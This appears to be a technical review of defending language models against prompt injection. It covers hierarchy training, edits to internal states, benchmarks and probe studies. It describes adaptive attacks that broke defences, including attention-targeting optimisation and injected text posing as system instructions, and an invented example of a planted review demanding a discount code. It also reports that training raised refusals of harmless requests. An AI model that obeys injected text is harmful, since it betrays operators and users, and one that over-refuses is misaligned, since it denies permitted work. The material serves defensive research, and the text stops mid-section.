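# Protecting system instructions by editing a language model's internal representations

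## How injected text competes with system instructions, and where a defence can act

System instructions are text that the operator of a language model, usually a company building a product on it, places before a conversation to define the model's job and what it must not do. The operator intends these instructions to take priority over anything that users and tools supply later. In a prompt injection attack, text from a less trusted source, such as a web page the model has looked up, causes the model to follow it over the trusted instructions. This works because the model receives the operator's and the attacker's text as one stream of tokens (words or pieces of words).

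Developers have tried to protect system instructions in two ways. One is to train the model on examples of conflicting instructions in which the right answer follows the higher-ranked one. The other is to directly change the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes from the text. For example, an edit can mark each token with the trust level of its source, or reduce how much later computation draws on a suspect passage. Following one piece of text from the prompt to the answer helps show what such an edit could do that training could not.

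### From messages to a single sequence

For example, an online shop might run a support assistant whose system prompt (the block that holds the system instructions) contains a discount code and a rule never to reveal it. The assistant is allowed to apply the code once a member of staff has approved an order. A customer asks whether a certain kettle works on an induction hob. The assistant looks up the product page, where a stranger has planted an instruction among the reviews for AI assistants to reveal the shop's discount code.

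The software around the model, called the harness, now assembles the next input. It fetched or received each piece of text separately, so the source of each one is known. It converts each piece into token numbers, joins the pieces end to end and marks the joins with role tags, special tokens that indicate whose text comes next. A run of tokens from one source is called a span. The shop's input has one span each for the system prompt, the customer's question, the assistant's request to look up the page and the page itself.

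OpenAI's *Harmony Response Format* (2025) describes how messages are marked for the company's gpt-oss models. One special token opens a message, a short header gives the role, a second special token separates the header from the content, and a third closes the message. Each special token has its own reserved number, such as 200006 for the opening one. When instructions conflict, the format ranks the five roles in this order: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. (What is usually called the system prompt goes in the developer message, while the system message holds things like the current date.) The role is marked only at the edges of a message, so a word in the content, such as "discount", has the same token number no matter who wrote it.

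OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, assigns authority to these roles. The application sets each message's role, and the model never generates it. Developer messages outrank user messages, and tool outputs have no authority by default, so the model should treat any instruction on the product page as information about the page. The *Model Spec* also says that when a developer pastes untrusted text into a message without special formatting, it can be extremely difficult for the model to tell an injected instruction from the developer's own.

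That is how models are meant to behave, but nothing in their architecture enforces it. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that models learn to give system messages precedence through training, although people often compare this precedence to operating system privileges, which are programmed in. The tags are also input that the model must interpret, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) presents evidence that a passage's style can override its tag inside the model.

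### What happens to a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and most work on internal edits assumes the account of them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first uses each token's number to look up a vector, called the token's embedding, in a table. At this point the vector depends only on the token, apart from any position information the design adds.

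Each token's embedding is the starting value of a vector at that token's position, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Information in the stream stays there until a later layer cancels it, so a mark added to a token at the input may still be readable dozens of layers later.

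Most of a layer's work happens at each position separately. Attention heads are the exception: they move information between positions. From the residual stream, a head computes three vectors for every token, namely a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, and the better the match, the more of that token's value it copies over. The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer:

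$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and $d_k$ is the length of a key vector; dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. For a single position with scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$, the softmax gives token $j$ the attention weight

$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

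A head's attention weights always add up to one, so more weight on one span leaves less for the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head that influences the assistant's answer can attend to only two tokens, one from the shop's rule with a score of 2 and one from the planted sentence with a score of 3. The rule gets 27% of the weight and the planted sentence gets 73%. A real model has thousands of tokens and hundreds or thousands of heads that do different jobs, but each head divides its attention in this way.

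The serving software stores the keys and values for the whole conversation in the KV cache, which avoids recomputing them at every step. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) explains that a token's entry depends on all the tokens before it and none of the tokens after it. The shop's rule comes first in the sequence, so its keys and values are already fixed when the product page arrives, and the planted sentence cannot alter them. Both the rule and the planted sentence are then in the cache, and the model's response depends on how much information the later positions take from each.

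A final step turns the residual stream at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again to get the next one. The model reveals the shop's code if, at the point where its answer could either reveal or withhold the code, information from the planted sentence affects these scores more than information from the rule.

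Two papers from the summer of 2026 describe failures in these terms, though for conflicts between the system prompt and the user. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) attributes them to the model internally giving too much weight to the lower-priority request. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on controlled conflicts and found that some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others the channel an instruction came through made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, usually followed the user. A simple linear readout of its residual stream could predict which instruction it would follow, and adding a suitable vector to the stream raised the rate at which it obeyed the system prompt from 13% to 53%.

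This is encouraging for interventions inside the model, with some reservations. The vector that worked was an average of directions fitted to individual conflicts. Directions chosen mainly because they separated the outcomes well across all the conflicts gave much weaker control, so a direction that helps predict the model's behaviour does not necessarily help change it. The steering test also covered only one model and four conflicts, all about formatting, wording and style, which are very different from a stranger's attempt to extract a secret.

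### Where a defence can act

The path from prompt to answer offers six places to intervene.

| Place | What the defender changes | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | The system prompt, or the delimiters around outside text | The shop adds a warning that product pages may contain false instructions |
| Training data | The model's weights, by way of examples | The developer trains on cases where a page asks for a secret and the right answer keeps it |
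| Embeddings | The vector with which each token enters the model | Every token of the product page enters with a mark that means "data" |
| Attention weights | The share of a head's reading that each span receives | Some heads read less of the page, or more of the rule |
| Cached values | The stored vectors of a span | The software strengthens what it has stored for the rule |
| Residual stream | The running vector at chosen positions | The software subtracts a direction linked to obedience at the page's positions |

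Rewording the prompt is the easiest defence to apply, and developers tried it early. Spotlighting puts delimiters around untrusted text and tells the model how to treat it, while prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested both defences against a fixed set of known attacks and found attack success rates as low as 1%. When an automated search adapted the attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 95% for both.

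Training changes the model itself. In hierarchy training, developers fine-tune the model on conflicts between sources so that it learns, as OpenAI puts it, to prioritise instructions by trust level. But the trained model still has to work out which source it is reading before it can apply what it has learned. It may rely on the role tag, but it may also rely on tone, position, or a claim in the text about who wrote it, and an attacker controls much of that. The model could also learn to recognise common attacks instead of sources. Ye and colleagues distinguish a model that perceives a passage as tool output from one that has only memorised what common attacks look like. Both would refuse a familiar attack, but only the first could be expected to refuse an unfamiliar one.

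Because the harness fetched the page, it can give each of the page's tokens a numerical privilege label that marks it as untrusted, and pass these labels to the model along with the text. A review on the page can claim to come from the shop's management, but it cannot change its labels, which the harness stores outside the text. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) base their defence on this external trust boundary. They argue that the model therefore does not need to infer which sources deserve trust, and that the remaining problem is routing attention.

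The idea is an old one in computer security. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) compares the situation with processors that can mark regions of memory as non-executable, so that the machine will not run anything an attacker writes there. A label inside a transformer gives weaker protection, because it can only shift some numbers in the computation. The model still processes the page, because the assistant needs it to answer the question about the hob.

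In the invented head from before, if the software lowers the score of every untrusted token by 2.3 before the softmax, the planted token's weight relative to the rule's falls to a tenth of what it was. The split between the rule and the planted token changes from 27:73 to 79:21. An attacker cannot forge the label or remove the penalty, but can look for wording that scores high enough to overcome it or that influences the model through other heads. Only attacks on the finished defence can show how hard that is.

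Some internal edits still require training. A new mark on the embeddings has no effect until the model is fine-tuned to recognise it. Other edits leave the original weights unchanged and need only the position of the span to strengthen or weaken, which the harness also supplies.

### Two boundaries

So far the attacker has been a stranger who wrote on a product page, but the customer could instead demand the code directly. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the customer's attempt direct injection and the stranger's indirect injection. The same rule protects the same secret in both cases, but a defence against direct injection has to separate the system instructions from the customer's messages rather than from the text on the page.

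A defence against text injected through a product page has to separate trusted instructions from data. Nothing on the page needs obeying, so a defender can try to suppress instruction-following there entirely, provided the assistant can still use the facts. That approach doesn't work for customers, because the assistant exists to do what they ask unless a request conflicts with the shop's rules. The system and the user both give legitimate instructions, so the defence has to give one priority when they conflict. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) draws the same distinction, reserving "instruction hierarchy" for the question of which instruction prevails and treating the separation of instructions from data as a related property.

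Results for the boundary between the system prompt and the user do not carry over to the boundary between trusted text and tool outputs, or vice versa. In the typical set-up of *Heads of Security*, the system prompt and the user's message both count as trusted, and only tool outputs count as untrusted. This may stop instructions injected through tool outputs, but it does not protect the system prompt from the user. A developer could label the user's message as untrusted too, but would then have to show that the assistant still serves its users. The steering result on Llama-3.1-8B has the opposite gap, since it covers conflicts between the system prompt and the user but includes no retrieved pages.

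Models also break system prompts when nobody is attacking. Mu and colleagues added between 1 and 20 simple if-then rules to the system prompt of a text adventure game. The tests involved no conflict with the user, no adversarial text and no long context, yet the pass rates of all five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, fell towards zero as the number of rules grew. Newer models may do better than these, which date from early 2025, but the real system prompts in their collection had about five such rules on average. Studies of the boundary between system and user instructions therefore need to measure how often a model breaks a rule without an attack before attributing failures to an attacker.

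### How researchers measure a defence

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves the goal. For the shop, it would be the share of poisoned pages that lead the assistant to give away the code. Defenders want a low ASR, but it means little without a measure of utility, which is how well the defended model still does its legitimate work, because an assistant too damaged to read a product page will also fail to carry out the instructions on it. Debenedetti and colleagues saw a mild version of this in 2024 among undefended models. The more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because the weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even after falling for the injection.

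AgentDojo is a standard test for the boundary between trusted instructions and data. It places a tool-using model in four simulated settings (office work, Slack, travel booking and banking) and plants the attacker's instructions in the data that the tools return. The first version paired 97 user tasks with injected goals to make 629 test cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations. Code then checks the final state of the simulated setting, for instance whether money has left the account, to decide whether the user's task and the attacker's goal succeeded.

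Papers that use AgentDojo commonly report three metrics. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the model completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of test cases with an injection in which the model completes the user's task without any harmful side effect. Targeted attack success rate (ASR) is the share in which the attacker gets the specific result that the injection asked for. The last two need not add up to 100%, since an injection can stop the model from completing the user's task without achieving the attacker's goal.

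The SEP ("Should it be Executed or Processed?") score, from Zverev and colleagues, tests the same boundary without an attacker. Each of its 9,160 items combines a task, data for the task, and a probe, which is a short unrelated instruction. In one item, the task is to judge the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The researchers run the model once with the probe among the instructions, where it should answer the question, and once with the probe in the data, where it should treat the question as more text to classify. Each item also has a witness, a word (in this example, "murder") that should appear only if the model has carried out the probe.

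Write $y_i^{I}$ for the output on item $i$ with the probe among the instructions, $y_i^{D}$ for the output with the probe in the data, and $w_i$ for the witness. The score is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{sep}}=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{w_i\in y_i^{I}\ \text{and}\ w_i\notin y_i^{D}\}}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{w_i\in y_i^{I}\}}$$

The score is the share of probes that the model ignores when they appear in the data, out of those it executes when they appear in the instructions. If a model gives the witness for 800 of 1,000 probes in the instructions, and for 200 of those 800 it also gives the witness when the probe is in the data, its score is 600/800, or 75%. The 800 out of 1,000 is reported separately as SEP utility, because a model that rarely executes probes anywhere can still get a high separation score.

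A more abstract version of the definition compares the model's behaviour on the task $s$ with data $x+d$ and on the task $s+x$ with data $d$, where $x$ is the probe. If a model joins instructions and data into one string, both inputs become $s+x+d$, and the separation is exactly zero. Any separation in a real model must therefore come from its tags, the wording around the data, or something a defender has added inside the model. Zverev and colleagues found that none of the models they tested separated instructions and data well, and that prompting and fine-tuning either helped little or reduced utility. *ASIDE* (2025), a defence that rotates the embeddings of data, uses the score as its main measure. A high score does not show that a model is secure, because the probes are harmless questions that are not designed to get past a defence.

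A static attack is injected text written without knowledge of the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises the text against the defended model, and the methods available depend on the attacker's access. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, either the text alone or the text with the model's probabilities. A white-box attacker has the weights and internal states, and can calculate how each change in the input would change the output. The standard white-box gradient attack is GCG, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to optimise one short string.

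The attacker's computing budget matters as much as their access to the model. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers ample computing power because they don't consider a defence protective if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day. They attacked twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and achieved rates above 90% against the majority. Shilov and colleagues instead record how much computation a white-box attack needs to reach a given success rate, so their measure can credit a defence that slows an attacker without stopping them. It would be inaccurate to treat either kind of figure as a ranking of defences.

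Nasr and colleagues tested each defence largely on the benchmark its inventors had chosen, and they warn that the results are not necessarily comparable across defences.

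## Training a model to rank its instructions: the text-level approach

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) describe OpenAI's hierarchy training in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. Language models at the time could give text from a web page as much authority as the system prompt. The researchers compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full access to the machine. They fine-tuned a model to prioritize system messages over user messages, and user messages over tool outputs.

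Lower-ranked instructions are often harmless, so the model also has to learn when to follow them. If the system prompt sets up a car-sales bot, the bot should answer in Spanish when a user asks it to, but it should not agree to sell a car for $1. To teach compliance, the researchers split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. To teach resistance, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the conflicting instruction, or to refuse if it could not proceed. They trained it to ignore all instructions found in web pages.

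The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the results are dated. Training improved resistance to attempts to extract the system prompt by 63%. It also helped against attacks that the researchers had left out of the training data, such as attempts to extract a password from the system prompt and injections through tools other than the browser. But the model also refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected it to remain vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks, and they suggested giving messages at different levels their own embeddings as a next step.

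### One training pair

Suppose the shop from the earlier example wants its assistant to ignore the instruction in the planted review. A training example starts with an input $x$, which contains the system prompt with its rule about the discount code, the customer's question about the hob, and the product page with that instruction. The good answer $y^{+}$ says only that the kettle works on induction hobs. The bad answer $y^{-}$ reveals the code.

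Supervised fine-tuning uses only the good answer. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer $y$ after reading $x$. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y^{+}_t\mid x,\,y^{+}_{<t})$$

which falls as each token of the good answer becomes more probable. The bad answer becomes less likely only because the good one takes up more of the probability.

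Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both answers. It compares the model in training with $\pi_0$, a frozen copy of the model from before training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{+}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and training raises the log-probability of the good answer by 5 and lowers that of the bad answer by 20. The bracket is then 2.5, the loss is 0.08, and the pair has little further effect on the weights.

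Neither formula includes who wrote each piece of text, so the model can lower its loss by using any feature that happens to separate the planted sentence from the real request.

### From StruQ to Meta-SecAlign

Two academic defences apply these losses to the boundary between trusted instructions and data. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets et al., 2025) describes both. StruQ (2024) marks off the data with reserved tokens, and a filter deletes those tokens from untrusted text so that an attacker cannot end the data section early. Its developers then used supervised fine-tuning on clean and poisoned examples. SecAlign (2024) kept the reserved tokens and the filter but switched to DPO. Both defences brought the success rate of known handwritten attacks close to zero. The white-box attack GCG still succeeded against StruQ about 60% of the time, but almost never against SecAlign.

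In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign, and the share of AgentDojo tasks it completed when there was no attack fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign's training examples always had the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned, in part, to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the last instruction was often the user's own request, and the model returned an empty answer.

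Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning instead. It also has the undefended model write both training answers, the good one from the clean input and the bad one from the planted instruction alone. Most of the instructions are ordinary. For example, a user asks for a recipe, the data contains "omelette", and the planted instruction is a question about the origins of yoga. The defence was weaker when GPT-5 wrote the answers, with an ASR of 36.2% on the SEP data compared with 4.0% when the model wrote its own. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between GPT-5's style and that of the model being trained.

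With both changes, the 70B model completed 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks, and the success rate of static attacks on that benchmark fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. The model completed more tasks than the undefended version because it less often omitted tool calls or repeated them endlessly, but the other trained models did not show this gain. The model could still handle text that looks like instructions. When asked to rephrase commands without carrying them out, it did so correctly 78.9% of the time, up from 19.8% before training.

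Chen and colleagues ran the same static tests on commercial models by placing the injections in the output of a dummy tool. The ASR for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro was 0.2% and 2.3% respectively on AgentDojo, and 52.6% and 74.6% on SEP. The models rarely made the tool calls an attacker wanted, but they often answered stray questions in the data, perhaps because such questions are harmless. The companies also use defences outside the model, so we cannot attribute the low figures to hierarchy training alone.

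### What adaptive attacks did

Pandya and colleagues suspected that SecAlign resisted GCG more because the attack was weak than because the defense was strong. On 50 examples, a search that tried random tokens did about as well as GCG, so the gradients barely helped GCG choose tokens.

Their own white-box attack, ASTRA, goes after the model's attention. Let $J$ be the positions of the planted instruction and $a_j$ the attention weight that a head gives to position $j$ just before the model answers. For each head, the attacker tries to reduce

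$$1-\sum_{j\in J}a_j$$

which reaches zero when the head attends to nothing but the planted instruction. The attack gives more weight to heads whose attention strongly affects the probability of the attacker's target word, and ignores those with little effect. Once it has found tokens that draw attention to the planted instruction, ordinary GCG continues from there.

Against the SecAlign version of Llama-3-8B, an attacker who could add 25 tokens succeeded 57.5% of the time with ASTRA and 32.5% with GCG alone. With 35 tokens, the rates were 72.5% and 45%. Against the Mistral-7B version, ASTRA reached 75% with only 20 tokens. Each figure comes from just 40 examples, and the attacker only had to make the answer begin with "Hacked". The attacker also knew the weights and the entire prompt, which is far more than the stranger on the product page would know. The result still matters for the defences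 in this reference, because an attacker can also optimise against the attention weights that a defender might edit.

Meta-SecAlign resisted GCG somewhat better than SecAlign did, but still not well. On the 70B model, the attack succeeded 47.1% of the time, compared with 53.8% for SecAlign and 98.1% for the undefended model.

Attackers can also succeed without gradients. Nasr and colleagues used a genetic search in which a language model proposes changes to the injected text and the search keeps the variants that work best. On AgentDojo, this raised the ASR against Meta-SecAlign from 2% to 96%. Against StruQ, they used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to write text that made the defended model print a chosen phrase. It succeeded in every case they tested. Most of the successful texts posed as system-level instructions. One opened with the word "System" and said that the output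 needed a validation token. StruQ's filter deletes reserved tokens but doesn't remove ordinary words that imitate a system prompt.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that Meta-SecAlign gives essentially no protection against adaptive attackers. They compare this result with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Image models became meaningfully robust only when researchers optimised new attacks against them during training, and only to the kinds of attack used.

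### Training against a live attacker

Nasr also co-authored OpenAI's attempt to do this for the instruction hierarchy, *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026). The paper begins with an exact rule for resolving conflicts, which starts with the highest-ranked role and works downwards. Let $A$ be the set of answers that the roles so far allow, and $C$ the set that would satisfy the next role down. If the two sets share any answers, the allowed set becomes $A\cap C$. Otherwise it stays $A$.

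The shop's rule allows only answers that don't contain the code, and the customer's question narrows these to answers about the hob. None of those answers would satisfy a demand for the code, so the model should ignore the demand. Taken literally, this way of ranking instructions would also let a product page add any instruction that doesn't contradict those ranked above it, such as a request to praise another kettle.

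Each training task consists of a high-ranked instruction, a gap for a lower-ranked message, and a short Python program that checks the answer. The instructions are deliberately easy to follow when no other message conflicts with them, such as including the word "kiwi", outputting valid JSON, or never revealing a PIN. During training, an attacker model writes a message for the gap, tries it on the current version of the defended model, and revises it based on the result of the check. Reinforcement learning then rewards the defended model for answers that pass. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, such as one for a password that the system prompt says is not confidential, and refusing these counts as a failure. Without such tasks, the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.95 to 0.83.

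Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini in this way. Across 16 benchmarks, it followed the higher-ranked instruction in an average of 94.1% of conflicts, up from 84.1% before training. On OpenAI's own test conversations, its score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 when system and user instructions conflicted, but stayed at 0.86 when system and developer instructions conflicted. Its resistance to a fixed set of injections in tool outputs rose from 0.44 to 1.00. Its general ability barely changed, although its win rate in chat against the older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%.

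In the study, 127 paid workers also attacked the models, refining their attempts and competing for bounties that were usually $510 per target. They broke 36.2% of tasks on the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% on the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model (an average of 52, compared with 33). Adding a second model to check the answers reduced the trained model's rate to 7.1%. The workers tested the model on the same types of task it had trained on, so these figures are weaker evidence about other kinds of rules. When the researchers trained an attacker model against the finished defender, the attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing.

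Other work changes the training examples or the loss. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) builds each preference pair from two conflicting text-processing instructions and produces the answers by running a Python version of each instruction. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy to five levels and makes the loss depend on how serious a violation is.

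### Two repairs to the training signal

Both replies to the attacks on Meta-SecAlign use something available only during training, namely the same input without the planted instruction.

Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, point out that DPO and most reinforcement learning give one verdict on a whole answer. If the shop's assistant correctly says that the kettle works on induction hobs and then adds the discount code, a single verdict does not tell it which half was wrong. SecOPD instead scores every token. The model in training reads the poisoned input $x_a$ and writes an answer $z$. A frozen copy of the original model reads the clean input $x_c$ and reports how probable it finds each token of that answer. The score for token $t$ is

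$$A_t=\log\pi_0(z_t\mid x_c,z_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(z_t\mid x_a,z_{<t})$$

For a word about the hob, the two probabilities will be similar and the score will be near zero. Now suppose the model gives the first word of the leak a probability of 0.5. The frozen copy's input leaves out the planted instruction, so the copy needs no defence of its own and gives the same word a probability of 0.001. The score is then −6.2, and training makes that word much less likely.

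Peng and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B with PISmith, which uses reinforcement learning to train a new attacker model against each defence from the defence's outputs alone. With ten attempts per SEP example, PISmith succeeded on 97.9% of examples against the undefended model, 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% against SecOPD. Reinforcement learning with one score per answer lowered the rate only to 61.2%, which supports their diagnosis. Average utility stayed at 88.1%. SecOPD's advantage was much smaller on AgentDojo, where static attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time against SecOPD and 5.5% against Meta-SecAlign.

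Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, find the fault in the reference model. DPO keeps the trained model close to the frozen copy, which helps to preserve its abilities. But in the DPO loss the frozen copy also reads the poisoned input, where it tends to obey the attacker, so training pulls the model back towards the behaviour it is supposed to unlearn. SecPO has the frozen copy read the clean input instead:

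$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SecPO}}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x_a)}{\pi_0(y^{+}\mid x_c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x_a)}{\pi_0(y^{-}\mid x_c)}\right)$$

For any one example, the new loss moves the weights in the same direction as DPO but by a different amount. If the planted sentence shifts the undefended model's log-odds towards the bad answer by 30, and $\beta=0.1$, the bracket starts at −3 instead of 0, and the first push on the weights is almost twice as strong as under DPO. If the planted sentence has no effect on the undefended model, the two losses are the same. Training therefore concentrates on the injections that most affect the undefended model.

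Chen and colleagues combine this loss with adversarial training. For each example, a language model tries up to 240 times to find a strong injection against the current version of the model being trained. This took 18 hours on 16 H200 processors for Llama-3.1-8B. The team then reused the injections as a fixed training set for Qwen3.6-27B, with the following results.

| Test on Qwen3.6-27B | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with adversarial training |
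|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, genetic search, 800 attempts (ASR) | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| SEP, tree search, 800 attempts (ASR) | 100% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| SEP, PISmith, 10 attempts (ASR) | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| AgentDojo, genetic search, 800 attempts (ASR) | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

The AgentDojo attack is the one Nasr and colleagues used to break Meta-SecAlign, and the 8.8% is seven cases out of 80. None of the three attack methods in the table appeared in training. Compared with Meta-SecAlign, adversarial training alone reduced the adaptive ASRs by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, and switching from DPO to the new SecPO loss reduced them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

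This is a large improvement over 2025, when adaptive attacks made trained defences look almost worthless. It applies to attackers who can query the model but cannot read its weights, and to injections in data from a benign user's tools. Neither SecOPD nor SecPO covers a customer who demands the code directly.

Chen and colleagues also compared their model with commercial ones on DTaP-Bench, a set of fixed but strong injections in realistic agent tasks. Attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time against their model, 20.8% against GPT-5.5 and 8.1% against Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough because each model ran in a different harness and the Claude figure comes from the benchmark's own publication.

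### Training changes attention too

Hierarchy training, like internal edits, affects a model's internal states, because it changes the weights that determine them. *HIPO* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines one such change, at the boundary between the system prompt and the user.

HIPO is a form of reinforcement learning that treats obedience to the system prompt as a requirement and helpfulness to the user as the goal. A judge model scores each answer twice, once for each. Training maximises the average score for the user, $J_{\mathrm{user}}$, subject to

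$$J_{\mathrm{sys}}(\theta)\ge\tau$$

where $J_{\mathrm{sys}}$ is the average score for obeying the system prompt and $\tau$ is a threshold, here 0.7. While the average is below the threshold, the training software steadily increases the weight on the system prompt's score. Once the average is above it, that weight falls again and training can concentrate on the user. On prompts where the two conflict, the small model Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.56 to 0.70 for the system prompt and from 0.26 to 0.47 for the user. Supervised fine-tuning reached 0.60 and 0.36.

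Chen and colleagues then used 200 prompts to compare this model's attention before and after training. They measured attention at the last token before the answer and averaged it over the heads in each layer that attended furthest back. The share on the system prompt rose from 0.8222 to 0.8272, while the share on the user's message fell from 0.0991 to 0.0951. The training objective does not include attention, so the shift is a by-product of rewarding obedience. The shift is only about half a percentage point, and the researchers note that attention weights do not strictly prove causation. A change this small seems unlikely to explain the whole gain in obedience, so training probably altered other parts of the computation.

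Both approaches therefore change the model internally, but they differ in how the change is chosen. In hierarchy training, the optimiser changes whatever lowers the loss, and researchers have to find out afterwards what changed. With an internal edit, the defender chooses the place in advance, which makes the change easier to inspect but not necessarily right. Chen and colleagues also tried Split-Softmax, which increases attention to the system prompt while the model runs. With this method, Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.57 for the system prompt and 0.21 for the user on the same conflicts, so it followed the system prompt hardly more than before and was somewhat less helpful.

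## Whether models represent who is speaking: the role-probe experiments

Suppose the shop's assistant gives away the discount code. The model may have represented the planted sentence as something the customer wrote, or it may have correctly represented it as text from a product page and followed it anyway. The leak looks the same either way, but a defence that marks tokens with their source could help in the first case and would do little in the second.

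Ye and colleagues looked inside models to find out which of these happens. They argue that prompt injection works because models confuse the sources of text, which they call role confusion. Their evidence comes from classifiers they call role probes.

### Training a probe on identical text

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state without changing it. It takes the residual stream vector $h_t$ at one token and gives each role $r$ a probability:

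$$P(r\mid h_t)=\frac{e^{w_r\cdot h_t+b_r}}{\sum_{r'}e^{w_{r'}\cdot h_t+b_{r'}}}$$

Training sets the weights $w_r$ and $b_r$ and does not change the language model. The roles are system, user, tool output, the assistant's answer, and the reasoning (chain of thought) the model writes before it answers. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the reasoning role "CoTness", that of the user role "Userness", and so on.

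Ordinary conversations would make poor training data for such a probe because the text inside user tags also reads like something a user would write, such as a question or a request. A probe could score well by recognising questions, so a high score would not show what the tags do.

The researchers therefore took 250 passages of web text and made five versions of each, one wrapped in each role's tags. The words are identical in all five versions, so only the tags can account for a difference between them. The researchers gave the probe only the vectors at the words inside the tags, and they added random filler text to keep the passages at comparable positions.

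### When style and tags disagree

The first test used a short conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness. When the researchers removed every tag, it still averaged 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, as if a user had pasted it in, the reasoning scored 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness.

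That result comes from one conversation on one model, but a larger test gave a similar one. Ye and colleagues wrapped 200 real conversations in tool tags, which is roughly what happens when a web page contains text that sounds like a user. In four open models, the users' sentences kept a Userness of 76% to 88%, and their Toolness stayed below 20%. Style had a much larger effect than the tags, though the tags did have some. In gpt-oss-20b, for example, they raised Toolness from zero to 9%.

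The probe learned only from tags, yet it responds to untagged text that sounds like reasoning. Tags and style must therefore shift the residual stream in overlapping directions. Style was the same across the versions of each training passage, so training did not penalize the probe for using directions that style also affects. The model could still represent the real tag along another direction that this probe does not measure.

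Models seem to recognize system prompts by their position, much as they recognize other roles by style. Text near the start of gpt-oss-20b's input scored close to 100% Systemness even without tags, while a correctly tagged system prompt inserted at the hundredth token scored about 5%. Ye and colleagues ran this test on only one model.

Behavioural tests on more models also cast doubt on how much the system role matters. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, put the same operator policy, with the same label, either in the real system message or in a user message at the start of the conversation. They tested 14 open models, most of them with reasoning both on and off. When the task was to choose a tool or a place to write a file, the models followed the policy in fewer conflicts if it was in the system message. This held in every case, by 6 to 49 percentage points.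 The tests involved no attacks, so the result concerns ordinary conflicts between instructions.

### From role confusion to successful attacks

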